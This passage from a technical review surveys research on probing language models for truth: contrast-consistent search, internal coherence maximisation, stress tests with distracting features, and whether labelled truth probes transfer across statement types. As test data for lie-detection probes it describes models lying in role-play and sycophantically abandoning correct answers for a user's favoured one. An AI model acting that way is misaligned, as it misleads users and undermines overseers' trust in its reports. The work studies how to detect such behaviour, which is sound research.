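However, a probe for how offensive a statement sounds could pass the same check. It would label the denial of a stereotype true and the stereotype false, so its contradiction index would be zero. Like the CCS loss, the check can expose incoherent probes but can't show that a coherent one tracks truth, so it offers no new defence against distractions.

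### Searching for labels instead of a direction

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) was a more ambitious response. Burns was one of its authors, as were Roger and Marks, who had both taken part in the debate over CCS. Its method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels rather than a direction in the activations. The labels must be coherent with one another according to a pretrained model, which is then trained on them.

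The search scores each set of labels by

α · Σ log P(label | its example and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The first part measures mutual predictability. It scores how probable each label is under the model, given all the other examples with their labels, and adds up the scores. The total is high if the labels follow a single concept that the model recognises. The second part penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to a maths problem as correct. It is meant to prevent trivial solutions such as labelling every example "true", which would also make the labels very predictable.

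The search begins with eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions this causes, and recalculates the score. It keeps every change that raises the score. To avoid getting stuck with early mistakes, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, but fewer as the search goes on. The direct repairs matter because the score's penalty for contradictions is comparatively weak. With α at 50, its usual starting value, raising the probability of one label from 0.6 to 0.9 adds about 20 points to the score, while removing one contradictory pair adds only about two.

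Unlike CCS, ICM also has a way to identify which group is the true one. For example, given the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "lying is more harmless than honesty", it is equally consistent to label only the first as true or only the second. But the model assigns a higher probability to the first labelling because it has learned what "harmless" and "true" mean.

The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of ICM with that of CCS and of training on existing labels. In GSM8K verification, the task is to judge whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct. In Alpaca, it is to judge which of two replies is more helpful and harmless.

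| Benchmark | CCS, best layer | ICM | Training on existing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K verification | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The existing labels are the correct answers for the first two benchmarks and one person's judgements for Alpaca. ICM also reached about 80% on guessing the sex of a blog's author, where the five annotators had managed 60%. In a larger trial, Wen and colleagues used ICM to help train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with production-quality human labels, but worse on maths and coding.

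*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* presents mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues' criticism. The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because the search could have settled on misconceptions, which are also a coherent set of beliefs. But a coherent set of labels may not be the one the user wants. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the method by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, adds that ICM gives limited control over the resulting model's behaviour and still needs people to describe the task.

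### How much the coherence search adds

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026), which Roger again co-authored, did for ICM roughly what Emmons had done for CCS. Prompting the model with a few randomly labeled examples recovered, on its own, between 53% and 93% of the gap between asking the model directly and prompting it with many correct labels. Then feeding the model's predictions back to it as new examples, while removing contradictions, recovered between 83% and 100%. Neither method calculates mutual predictability, though the second may increase it indirectly.

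Shrivastava and colleagues also found that correct answers had leaked into the TruthfulQA experiment. ICM's consistency rule required two answers to the same question to get the same label if they were actually both true or both false. Without the rule, four answers could be labelled in 16 ways, but with it only two ways remain. One answer that is obviously false to the model can then settle the labels of the rest. The leak can't explain the whole result, because removing the rule had made ICM only moderately worse on TruthfulQA. Still, it isn't quite accurate to call the 90.9% result "unsupervised".

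They also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the official code, its label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. When they increased the training data from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, training on correct labels gained around ten points, while the simple unsupervised methods they tested gained less or collapsed.

In an appendix, Shrivastava and colleagues report that a probe based on mutual predictability did about as well as CCS on several datasets. They explain that both methods look for a direction that separates the data by a wide margin.

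*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical defence. Many sets of labels are possible, so a learner needs a reason to prefer some over others. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best available guide, because it is the closest approximation to the process that generates the data. Coherent labels are the ones to which the model assigns the highest probability. But the data is largely text written by people. Where people are consistently wrong, the most probable labels could be wrong too, and Burns wanted a method without labels for that case.

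### The 2026 stress tests

Canavan and colleagues then tested these methods under less favourable conditions. They argued that the usual benchmarks make unsupervised methods look better than they are, because in them truth is the most salient feature, the training examples are balanced between true and false, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets that lack each of these properties.

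They tested salience on Llama 3.1 8B, comparing CCS and contrast-pair PCA with several prompting methods and with a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Instead of running ICM, which is slow and expensive, they used bootstrapped prompting. This method repeatedly feeds the model's predictions back to it as examples, and it had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's.

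Some distractions were planted, as in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, while others occurred naturally. LIAR consists of statements from a fact-checking website, labeled for accuracy and political leaning. Civil Comments consists of readers' comments on news, labeled for features such as toxicity.

| Dataset | What the prompt asks | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Which solution is correct | A professor's stated answer | Most methods lose more than 10 points |
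| GSM8K | Which solution is correct | Extra punctuation | Most stay within 5 points |
| GSM8K | Which solution is correct | Past or future tense | Most stay within 2 points |
| LIAR | Is the statement factually correct? | Political leaning | All except PCA ensembles follow political leaning more |
| Civil Comments | Is the comment sexually explicit? | Toxicity | All except bootstrapped prompting follow toxicity about as much or more |

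When the LIAR prompt was about political leaning instead, every method followed it correctly. Political leaning therefore seems more prominent than accuracy in the model, and most methods found it whatever the question was. The questions in the prompts were clear, so there was less room for ambiguity than in the experiments with Alice.

The probe trained on number comparisons had the same trouble, although people had labelled its training data. Labels on an easy task didn't teach it to ignore politics on a harder one, so the results don't favour every labelled method over CCS. They also fit Christiano's view that using labels matters less than how a model represents truth.

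Unbalanced data caused different problems. If every training example is a correct solution, every "true" text is right and every "false" text is wrong, so normalisation should remove the difference that CCS relies on. CCS and PCA did get significantly worse in this case but, oddly, did about as well as usual, or better, when every solution was incorrect. A more realistic task was to spot malicious sequences of computer commands after training on sequences that were 99% or 100% safe. No unsupervised method scored above 0.75 AUROC on this task.

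In the third kind of test, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and uncertain about the opinions, but none of the unsupervised methods showed this pattern clearly. In a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct, which is perfectly coherent but doesn't measure truth.

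### Two remedies, and what they mean for the defence

Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first was to train a probe on the CCS loss and the labelled number comparisons together, hoping that the labels would steer it away from irrelevant features. The second was an ensemble that summed the scores of 128 or 256 random probes or principal components. One version gave more weight to the probes that did well on the number comparisons. Another set the weights without labels and reversed any probe whose predictions differed from those of the rest of the ensemble on more than half of the examples.

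On LIAR, only the ensembles of principal components tracked accuracy more closely than political leaning. This somewhat supports Burns's idea of collecting many candidate features, since components below the top one evidently contained information about accuracy. But the same ensembles failed on Civil Comments, and neither remedy worked reliably across the tests. In a real application, a user wouldn't know which of these situations they were in.

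The defence that more unsupervised constraints would solve the problem is therefore weaker. The results on LIAR and Civil Comments are roughly what Farquhar and colleagues predicted for improved methods, before ICM and the 2026 ensembles existed. However, their prediction was mainly about simulated beliefs, not political leaning or toxicity.

The question remains open because nobody has reported running the full ICM search on these datasets, and because Llama 3.1 8B is a small model. On TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than correct labels with an 8-billion-parameter model but about equally well with a 70-billion-parameter one, so unsupervised methods may improve as models do. ICM's results also support a weaker version of the defence, that pretrained models can label many ordinary tasks with little or no help. But it is still hard to know when to trust those labels. On LIAR, the researchers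 needed fact-checkers' existing verdicts to tell that their methods were following politics.

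## Whether labelled truth probes transfer between kinds of statement

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) can only work if models have a truth direction, and the experiments with distractions left open whether they have one that holds across kinds of statement. The most direct test is to train a labelled probe on one kind of statement and see whether it transfers, meaning that it still works on another kind. A probe that has only picked up a quirk of its training data should fail. Probes that transferred to every kind of statement would support the claim that models have a universal truth direction.

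### Probes that failed on the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann challenged this idea in mid-2023, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They re-examined a method by Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained a small neural network on labelled activations to tell true statements from false ones. The network had done well even on topics missing from its training data, but all its training statements were affirmative. When Levinstein and Herrmann inserted "not" into the statements, accuracy dropped by roughly 20%, according to a survey of such results in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025).

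A model that encodes where Paris is should easily handle "Paris is not in Japan". Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probe had learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. They also tested CCS, and according to *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a summary of their work, both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways on LLaMA 30B. They also argued on conceptual grounds that such methods would probably fail even if language models do have beliefs.

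The misleading feature may be close association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so a probe for association would classify both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China" as true.

### The reply from Marks and Tegmark

Marks and Tegmark responded in *The Geometry of Truth* (October 2023) with more careful experiments on Llama-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote simple, uncontroversial statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, and which of two numbers is larger. They added negated versions, versions joined by "and" or "or", and three collections of more varied statements from earlier work.

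Marks and Tegmark first looked for where the model stores a statement's truth. They gave the model a prompt ending in "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced some of its activations with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement pushed the model towards answering "TRUE". They then trained probes on activations from that position, using logistic regression, the mean-difference direction and CCS. For CCS, they paired each city statement with its negation, and each "larger than" statement with its "smaller than" counterpart.

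Probes trained on both a statement and its opposite transferred better than probes trained on one form alone. For the city statements, most of the gain came on negated translations, so the probes may have improved largely because they had seen the word "not" in training. But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, even though the other datasets look nothing like number comparisons. On the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly with all three methods, including CCS, which used no labels.

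Marks and Tegmark also considered whether a probe might detect probable sentences instead of true ones, since language models learn to predict text. For Llama-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability was 0.95 on the translations. On the negated translations it was −0.89, because the model still assigns high probability to the right translation after "does not mean", which makes the statement false. A probe for probable text should therefore do worse than chance on negated translations. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on ordinary text with likely or unlikely endings, and these did fall below chance on datasets where truth and probability diverge.

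Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements are so uncontroversial that the experiments can't separate truth from what people commonly believe. The results therefore don't rule out Burns's guess that current models represent what a human would say is true.

### Whether the model uses the direction

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To check for this, Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones, then asked the model to label the statements "TRUE" or "FALSE". They scaled each direction so that adding it moved the probe's output for an average false statement to its output for an average true one. All the statements were Spanish translations, which none of the probes had been trained on.

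The first number in each cell of the table is for false statements and the second is for true ones. A 0 means that the change had no effect on the model's answers. A 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true statements, or labelled true statements false as confidently as it did false ones.

| Model | Training data | CCS | Logistic regression | Mean difference |
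|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Cities and negations | 0.31, 0.73 | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 |
| Llama-2-13B | Number comparisons | 0.08, 0.17 | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.26, 0.53 |
| Llama-2-70B | Cities and negations | 0.55, 0.96 | 0.61, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| Llama-2-70B | Number comparisons | 0.57, 1.02 | 0.54, 1.02 | 0.66, 1.03 |

The CCS directions had about as much influence as those from logistic regression, which used labels. The mean-difference direction usually had more, although all three classified the translations about equally well. This gives some support to Burns's idea of replacing the CCS probe with the difference between the averages of its two groups, though only indirectly, because Marks and Tegmark computed their averages from labels.

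Using translations weakens the experiment because true statements in that dataset are nearly always the probable ones. A mean-difference direction for *likely* text, computed from the dataset with likely and unlikely endings, scored 0.70 and 0.54 on Llama-2-13B. That is higher than either the CCS or the logistic regression direction scored on false statements.

### Two directions instead of one

Marks and Tegmark had shown that training on negated statements helps, but not why. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that the models they studied represent truth along two directions. The general truth direction points from false to true for every statement. The polarity-sensitive direction points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. In their approximation, the activation of a statement is

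a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average for statements of that topic and form, t_G is the general direction, and t_P is the polarity-sensitive one. The number τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

Suppose that the two directions are at right angles and equally long, and measure each statement from its average μ. Four statements about Paris then sit at the corners of a square:

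| Statement | General | Polarity-sensitive | Probe trained on affirmative statements | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The mean-difference direction for the two affirmative statements puts equal weight on both coordinates, so it separates those two statements but gives both negated ones a score of zero. Averaging over all four statements cancels the polarity-sensitive coordinate and leaves the general direction, which classifies all four correctly. This would explain both the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found and the fix that Marks and Tegmark found.

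Whether a probe trained on affirmative statements transfers to negated ones depends on the relative strength of the general truth direction and the polarity-sensitive one. If their lengths are g and s respectively, the probe gives a true negated statement a score of g² − s². It transfers when g is larger, does no better than chance when the two are equal, and labels true negated statements false and false ones true when s is larger.

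Bürger and colleagues learned the two directions from labelled statements on six topics, mainly using Llama-3-8B, and found similar pairs in models from the Gemma and Mistral families. The general direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 for affirmative and negated statements together. It also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations, none of which were in the training data. Schouten and Bloem's label-free formula later returned what look like the same two directions on city statements, since the polarity-sensitive direction tracks whether a statement would be true without its "not".

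After removing the two truth directions from the activations, Bürger and colleagues could still train a probe to separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. Some features evidently track truth only within one topic. The researchers also wrote that their evidence supports at least two dimensions, so other kinds of statement might reveal more.

### How CCS did in the same comparison

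The square also shows what CCS should do when its contrast pairs consist of a statement and its negation. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" have general coordinates of 1 and −1, and polarity-sensitive coordinates of 1 and 1. If Japan replaces France, the general coordinates are −1 and 1, and the polarity-sensitive coordinates are both −1. The two texts in a pair therefore always get opposite scores along the general direction, as the consistency loss requires. They always get the same score along the polarity-sensitive direction, so the loss there can't fall below the 0.2 that a constant guess achieves. Pairing each statement with its negation thus makes the CCS loss favour the general direction, which a labelled probe would need labelled negations to find.

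Bürger and colleagues used pairs of this kind. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across training runs on different samples of the data. Their own method classifies statements by the general direction, with a threshold that depends on whether the statement is negated.

| Test | CCS | Logistic regression | Mean difference | Bürger and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
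| Topics missing from training | 84.8 ± 6.4 | 94.6 ± 0.7 | 92.2 ± 0.4 | 93.9 ± 0.2 |
| Replies in role-play | 73 ± 12 | 79 ± 8 | 90.5 ± 1.5 | 93.8 ± 1.5 |

In the second test, Llama-3-8B played characters such as an estate agent, sometimes with a reason to lie about a house with termites. The accuracies are for 104 replies that were clearly honest or clearly lies.

CCS came last in both tests, though far above chance. Its large standard deviations suggest that some runs found a good direction and others didn't, which fits the instability that Schouten and Bloem saw between random starting points. CCS had another disadvantage in the second test. On a contrast pair, CCS compares two texts and its offset cancels out. An estate agent's reply has no matching denial and must be classified alone, so a badly placed threshold can ruin the result even if the direction is right. The same problem affected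 the labelled method. Bürger and colleagues found that the role-play replies separated almost perfectly along their general direction, and that most of their method's remaining errors came from the threshold.

### From facts to other tasks

These experiments all concern short factual statements. Around the same time, Liu, Chen and colleagues tested a much wider range of tasks in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024). They first confirmed that a probe trained on narrow data can transfer badly. A logistic regression probe trained on TruthfulQA scored 82% on new questions from that dataset but averaged only 54% on eight others. Asking Llama-2-7B whether each answer was correct did better on those eight, at 63%.

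Liu and colleagues then trained a probe on more than 40 datasets at once and tested it on three kinds of task it hadn't seen: completing sentences, answering short factual questions and summarising. Accuracy rose to about 70%, 14 points higher than with the earlier kind of probe trained on one dataset. The variety of the datasets mattered far more than their size, since an average of ten examples from each was enough for a good result.

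They took this as support for an optimistic hypothesis that a universal boundary between true and false may exist. The small number of examples does suggest that the probe is finding something simple in the model. But 70% is well below the accuracies of over 90% on factual statements, and a probe could reach it by combining several features that each work on some of the tasks.

Azizian and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in 2025. They trained separate probes on seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and school mathematics, and tested each probe on the other six. Probes transferred between three datasets of factual questions but failed to transfer between most other pairs, and the biology and mathematics probes were isolated from the rest. These main results are for Qwen 2.5 7B, and two other models gave similar results.

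They also tried several ways of rescuing transfer:

- A probe trained on six tasks still did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task.
- The best weighted sum of the six other probes' directions, fitted with labels from the seventh task, also fell short. A good direction for the seventh task therefore had a component that none of the others supplied.
- A more complicated classifier, with 16 small networks and a mechanism for choosing among them, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

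Azizian and colleagues describe the directions for different tasks as nearly orthogonal, but they use the term for any cosine similarity below 0.5, meaning any angle above 60 degrees. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional space would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a value of 0.3 or 0.4 could still reflect a substantial shared component. Similarity between directions also correlated only moderately with transfer (0.59). The failed transfers are therefore stronger evidence than the angles that the directions are specific to each task.

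Azizian and colleagues let the model answer each question and trained the probe to predict whether that answer was right, whereas Marks and Tegmark trained theirs to classify statements given to the model as true or false. A probe trained on the model's own answers may partly detect the model's confidence, and the signs of confidence could well differ between recalling a date and working through a sum. A model could represent the truth of given statements in the same way across tasks and still have no common signal for its own mistakes. Even so, the results count against any claim that one direction works for every purpose.

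### More capable models

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attributed the failure on negated statements to the model rather than the probe. In eight models, they trained four kinds of labelled probe on affirmative statements from Bürger and colleagues' six topics, then tested the probes on the negated versions.

| Models | Topics on which probes transferred to negated statements |
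|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, with and without chat training | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, with and without chat training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with and without instruction training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with instruction training | 6 of 6 |

The choice of probe hardly mattered for Llama-2-13B with chat training and stronger models. Bao and colleagues concluded that weaker models don't represent truth consistently and that simple probes are good enough once a model does. Burns and Christiano would have hoped for this result, since both were interested in whether future models would represent truth simply. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so the table shows only when the probes began to do better than chance, which is not enough to make them reliable.

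In their other, more demanding tests, probes trained only on simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B also worked on multiple-choice exam questions, and generally did better there than probes trained on the exam questions. It made almost no difference whether the examples earlier in the prompt had correct or incorrect answers. This test was similar to the one in which Burns and colleagues used absurd answers, but with probes trained on labels.

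In a trial with trivia questions, 55% of the model's own answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct. Only about 20% of the rejected answers were therefore correct, so the probe's rejections were usually right, but it also accepted many wrong answers. The trial also shows that the probe transferred from given statements to the model's own answers, at least for factual recall, where Azizian and colleagues had found transfer too.

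### Layers and harder questions

Each of these studies used activations from one or a few layers of each model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (April 2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probe had an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, it classified both kinds well.

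The strengths of the two directions explain the reversal. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction was the stronger. If the two directions are at right angles, these percentages are proportional to s² and g², so a probe trained on affirmative statements should reverse at layer 7, as it did. Marks and Tegmark had noticed the same progression in plots of Llama-2-13B, where the lines separating true from false for statements about cities and for their negations first pointed in opposite directions, then were at right angles, and finally lined up.

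Bürger and colleagues had used layer 12 of a closely related model, so Poulis and colleagues interpret the two-dimensional picture as a stage in a transition across layers rather than a universal property of how models represent truth. This partly supports the universal claim, because a single direction handles both kinds of statement in later layers. It also complicates the trend Bao and colleagues reported. They used layers 12 and 13 for the smaller models and layer 33 for the 70-billion-parameter ones, so some of the apparent effect of capability may come from how far each model's processing had progressed by the chosen layer.

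Poulis and colleagues then used harder statements. Some required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list, and others were equations with one to three operations.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Equations with one operation | Plain, negated and combined facts about cities | 0.96 |
| Counting in lists of two cities | Counting in lists of five cities | 0.57 |
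| Counting in lists of five cities | New lists of five cities | 0.82 |
| Equations with two operations | Equations with three operations | Below 0.65 |

The probe in the first row transferred very well, though it had not been trained on any sentences about cities. The middle two rows show the clearest failure. A probe trained on the longer lists could detect whether their counts were right, so the model's activations contained that information, but a probe trained on the shorter lists mostly missed it. A list of two can be checked by comparing two facts, without counting, which may be why the probe for short lists behaved like the probes for plain facts. The failure on three operations is harder to interpret, because the model may not have worked out the answer. Poulis and colleagues also note that longer problems make longer sentences, which might disrupt a probe for reasons unrelated to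 truth.

Asking the model "Is the following correct?" before each statement changed the directions too. For facts, the new directions were almost at right angles to the old ones, and probes trained without the question lost much of their accuracy in some layers when tested with it. Probes trained on equations transferred better to facts when both training and testing included the question. Labelled probes are therefore sensitive to the prompt, as Farquhar and colleagues had found for unsupervised probes.

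The claim that truth directions are universal is therefore less well supported than before. Poulis and colleagues cite a proposal that truth representations form a spectrum from general to specific, which fits the mixed results better. Bürger has also co-written a more cautious study, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026), which reported that many of the eight earlier probes it tested fail when a model plays a character who believes falsehoods.

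### Checking the wording

A probe might also transfer because the training and test statements share telltale words. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, October 2026) tested this by training classifiers only on the words and letter sequences in Marks and Tegmark's statements. These classifiers don't use a language model's activations, so a probe has to score higher than they do before its score can count as evidence about the model.

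For probes trained on cities and their negations and tested on negated translations, the floor was 0.50, which is chance, and the published scores were between 0.96 and 0.99. For probes trained on number comparisons and tested on translations, the floor was 0.49 and the published score was 0.97. Shared wording therefore doesn't explain the transfer between these datasets.

The exception is a probe trained and tested within the "larger than" or "smaller than" dataset, where a classifier using only the wording scored between 0.97 and 0.99. The numbers run from fifty-one to ninety-nine, so any sentence beginning "Fifty-one is larger than" is false, and a classifier can learn this from the words. A high score within those datasets is therefore almost no evidence about the model. A probe trained on them is still informative if it works on translations, because anything it may have learned about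 number words would not help there.

Negated translations are the best test case in this literature because their wording doesn't reveal whether they are true, and the false ones tend to be more probable as text than the true ones. Probes that classify them correctly must therefore be detecting something closer to truth, although that could still be common belief.

### From a truth direction to a search that finds it

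The transfer results are most relevant to how simply a model represents truth, which Christiano had called the core question. A rule tailored to statements about sums would rarely work on statements about cities, so a linear probe that transfers from one to the other is good evidence that the model represents the truth of simple statements simply.

Research now also suggests why a model might learn to do so. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts, then more slowly learned to separate true from false along a line, because distinguishing the two kinds of text helped it predict what came next. Burns had argued in 2022 that a good predictor would track truth for much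 the same reason. But a model could also learn a feature for any other set of statements that tend to occur together, such as the shared beliefs of a political group, because that would help prediction in the same way.

Even if labelled probes transfer between kinds of statement, a search without labels may not find the truth direction. A labelled probe is given the two groups and only has to find a direction that separates them, whereas CCS has to find the groups as well. CCS can therefore pick out a feature more prominent than truth, which a labelled probe can ignore if it doesn't help to predict the labels.

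Labels can make a large difference, as Bürger and colleagues' measurements show. Their two truth-related directions accounted for about 10% of the variation in the raw activations, but more than 60% after the researchers removed the differences between topics and used labels to average the true and false statements separately. Contrast pairs provide some of this benefit without labels by cancelling whatever the two texts share. This can be enough for CCS to work well, and it scored more than 95% on translations. But in Laurito and colleagues' random-word experiment, CCS usually missed a truth direction that a labelled probe found.

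The transfer experiments also don't test Christiano's prediction that reporting the truth would be simpler for a probe than predicting the labeller's answers. The labels in these datasets are correct and undisputed, so a probe would give the same answers either way.

Failed transfer is less of a problem for CCS than for labelled probes. A labelled probe must transfer if people can't label the hard questions, whereas CCS can train on those questions directly, as Burns had pointed out to Roger. It needs a truth direction for the hard questions, which may differ from the one for easier questions. Someone must then decide whether the two groups CCS produces have anything to do with truth, and which is the true one. A few easy questions with known answers may not be enough to settle this. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, someone who decided which group was true using affirmative statements,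 then applied the same probe to negated ones, would have got nearly every answer backwards.

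## Comparing, erasing and steering along truth directions

Two probes can point in very different directions and still give the same answers. Burns thought this was true of Roger's twenty probes, which were all accurate and at right angles to one another. Azizian and colleagues also relied partly on angles to argue that different tasks have different truth directions. But how much an angle matters depends on how the activations are spread out.

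### Angles that take the data into account

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compare probes by their Mahalanobis cosine similarity. Let w_A and w_B be the weights of two probes. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each activation varies and how closely each pair of activations varies together. The similarity is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

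Without Σ, this is the ordinary cosine similarity. With Σ, it equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

Suppose a model has two activations, each with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.98. Probe A reads only the first activation, with weights (1, 0), and probe B reads only the second, with weights (0, 1). The probes are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine similarity is 0. But w_Aᵀ Σ w_B is 0.98 and both terms under the square root are 1, so their Mahalanobis cosine similarity is 0.98. If the activations follow a bell curve centred on zero, the two probes' outputs have the same sign for about 94% of statements.

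In Ying and colleagues' data, nearly all the variation lies along fewer than 200 of 8,192 dimensions. Weights along the other dimensions hardly affect a probe's scores, but they can make two similar probes look unrelated.

Right angles between Roger's probes are therefore evidence neither for nor against Burns's explanation. The new measure, Mahalanobis cosine similarity, would settle the question only for the statements used to compute it. In the earlier example of 20 noisy numbers, if all 20 follow the truth, probes that read two different numbers have a similarity of 0.67. If ten of the numbers instead follow common opinion, which is right 95% of the time, a probe for truth and a probe for opinion have a similarity of 0.60, which is hard to tell apart from 0.67. On questions that common opinion gets wrong, their similarity drops to −0.67. Roger could have calculated these similarities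 without labels.

The covariance matrix also helps explain why removing the CCS direction barely affected later probes, while removing the mean-difference direction reduced them to chance. A commenter under *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* showed that removing w leaves behind anything correlated with the probe's score, and that one has to remove Σw instead. In the two-activation example, removing (1, 0) deletes the first activation but leaves the second, which is nearly a copy. Removing Σw, which is (1, 0.98), leaves only a quantity uncorrelated with the first activation. One would therefore expect Roger's two results even if there were a single truth-like feature.

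The same calculation supports Burns's untested idea of using the difference between the average activations of CCS's two groups. If the activations are normally distributed, that difference points along Σw, so erasing it would remove everything linearly related to the CCS probe's scores. It wouldn't remove information about truth that those scores missed.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

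Ying and colleagues mainly studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and repeated key tests on Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They collected true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional, such as how many sides a triangle has
- empirical, such as how many chromosomes people have
- logical, such as whether 99 is less than 100
- fictional, such as whether Peter Pan can fly
- ethical, in which the statement says whether an action was wrong

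Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, generated about 1,200 statements of each of the first four kinds, and the researchers removed the ambiguous ones. They adapted 4,000 ethical examples from an existing dataset.

They also built two sets of "lies". For the sycophantic set, they asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked again with a message from a user who claimed relevant expertise and favoured a particular answer. A response counted as a lie if the model dropped its original answer for the user's. Each lie had a matching honest case, in which the same user favoured the model's original answer. The model gave in on only 8.5% of questions.

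In the expectation-inverted set, ordinary true and false statements follow a request to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user expects falsehoods, Ying and colleagues count the *true* statements as lies.

Probes trained on labelled data scored an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from their own set, and they transferred well among the five kinds of truth. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But the same probes scored only about 0.55 on the two sets of lies.

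The probes' score of 0.55 on the expectation-inverted set is odd. A probe for literal truth should score close to 0 there, because the labels are reversed, and a probe for whether the model does what the user expects should score close to 1. These probes did neither, so the request to be dishonest must have disrupted the direction they used.

Failure on the sycophantic set may depend partly on what counts as a lie. A model that defers to a supposed expert might have changed its mind, and then a probe that detects no lie would be right. The model deferred more often when it had been less confident, which would make sense if it was treating the user's opinion as evidence. But Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly or confidently, so doubtful cases don't seem to explain the whole failure.

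A probe trained on all the sets together did well on every set, about as well as the best single-set probe for that set. Ying and colleagues infer that general directions exist and that training on one domain fails to find them. This joint direction has to accept true statements after an ordinary prompt and reject them after the request to be dishonest, so it doesn't track whether a statement is actually true, as the feature in Burns's third hypothesis must. It seems closer to honesty, or to giving the kind of answer that the context calls for.

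A joint probe can also succeed when the domains have nothing in common. Suppose one activation is 1 for true factual claims, −1 for false ones and 0 for replies to a user. Another is 1 for honest replies, −1 for sycophantic ones and 0 for factual claims. A probe that adds the two classifies both sets perfectly, although the model has no shared feature. A better test for a shared feature is to leave one domain out of the training data. Azizian and colleagues did this, and their probes fell short on the seventh task.

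### What the angles explain

Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity between two probes accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC when one probe was tested on the other's data (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Azizian and colleagues had found only a moderate relationship between similarity and transfer, which Ying and colleagues attribute to the use of ordinary cosine similarity.

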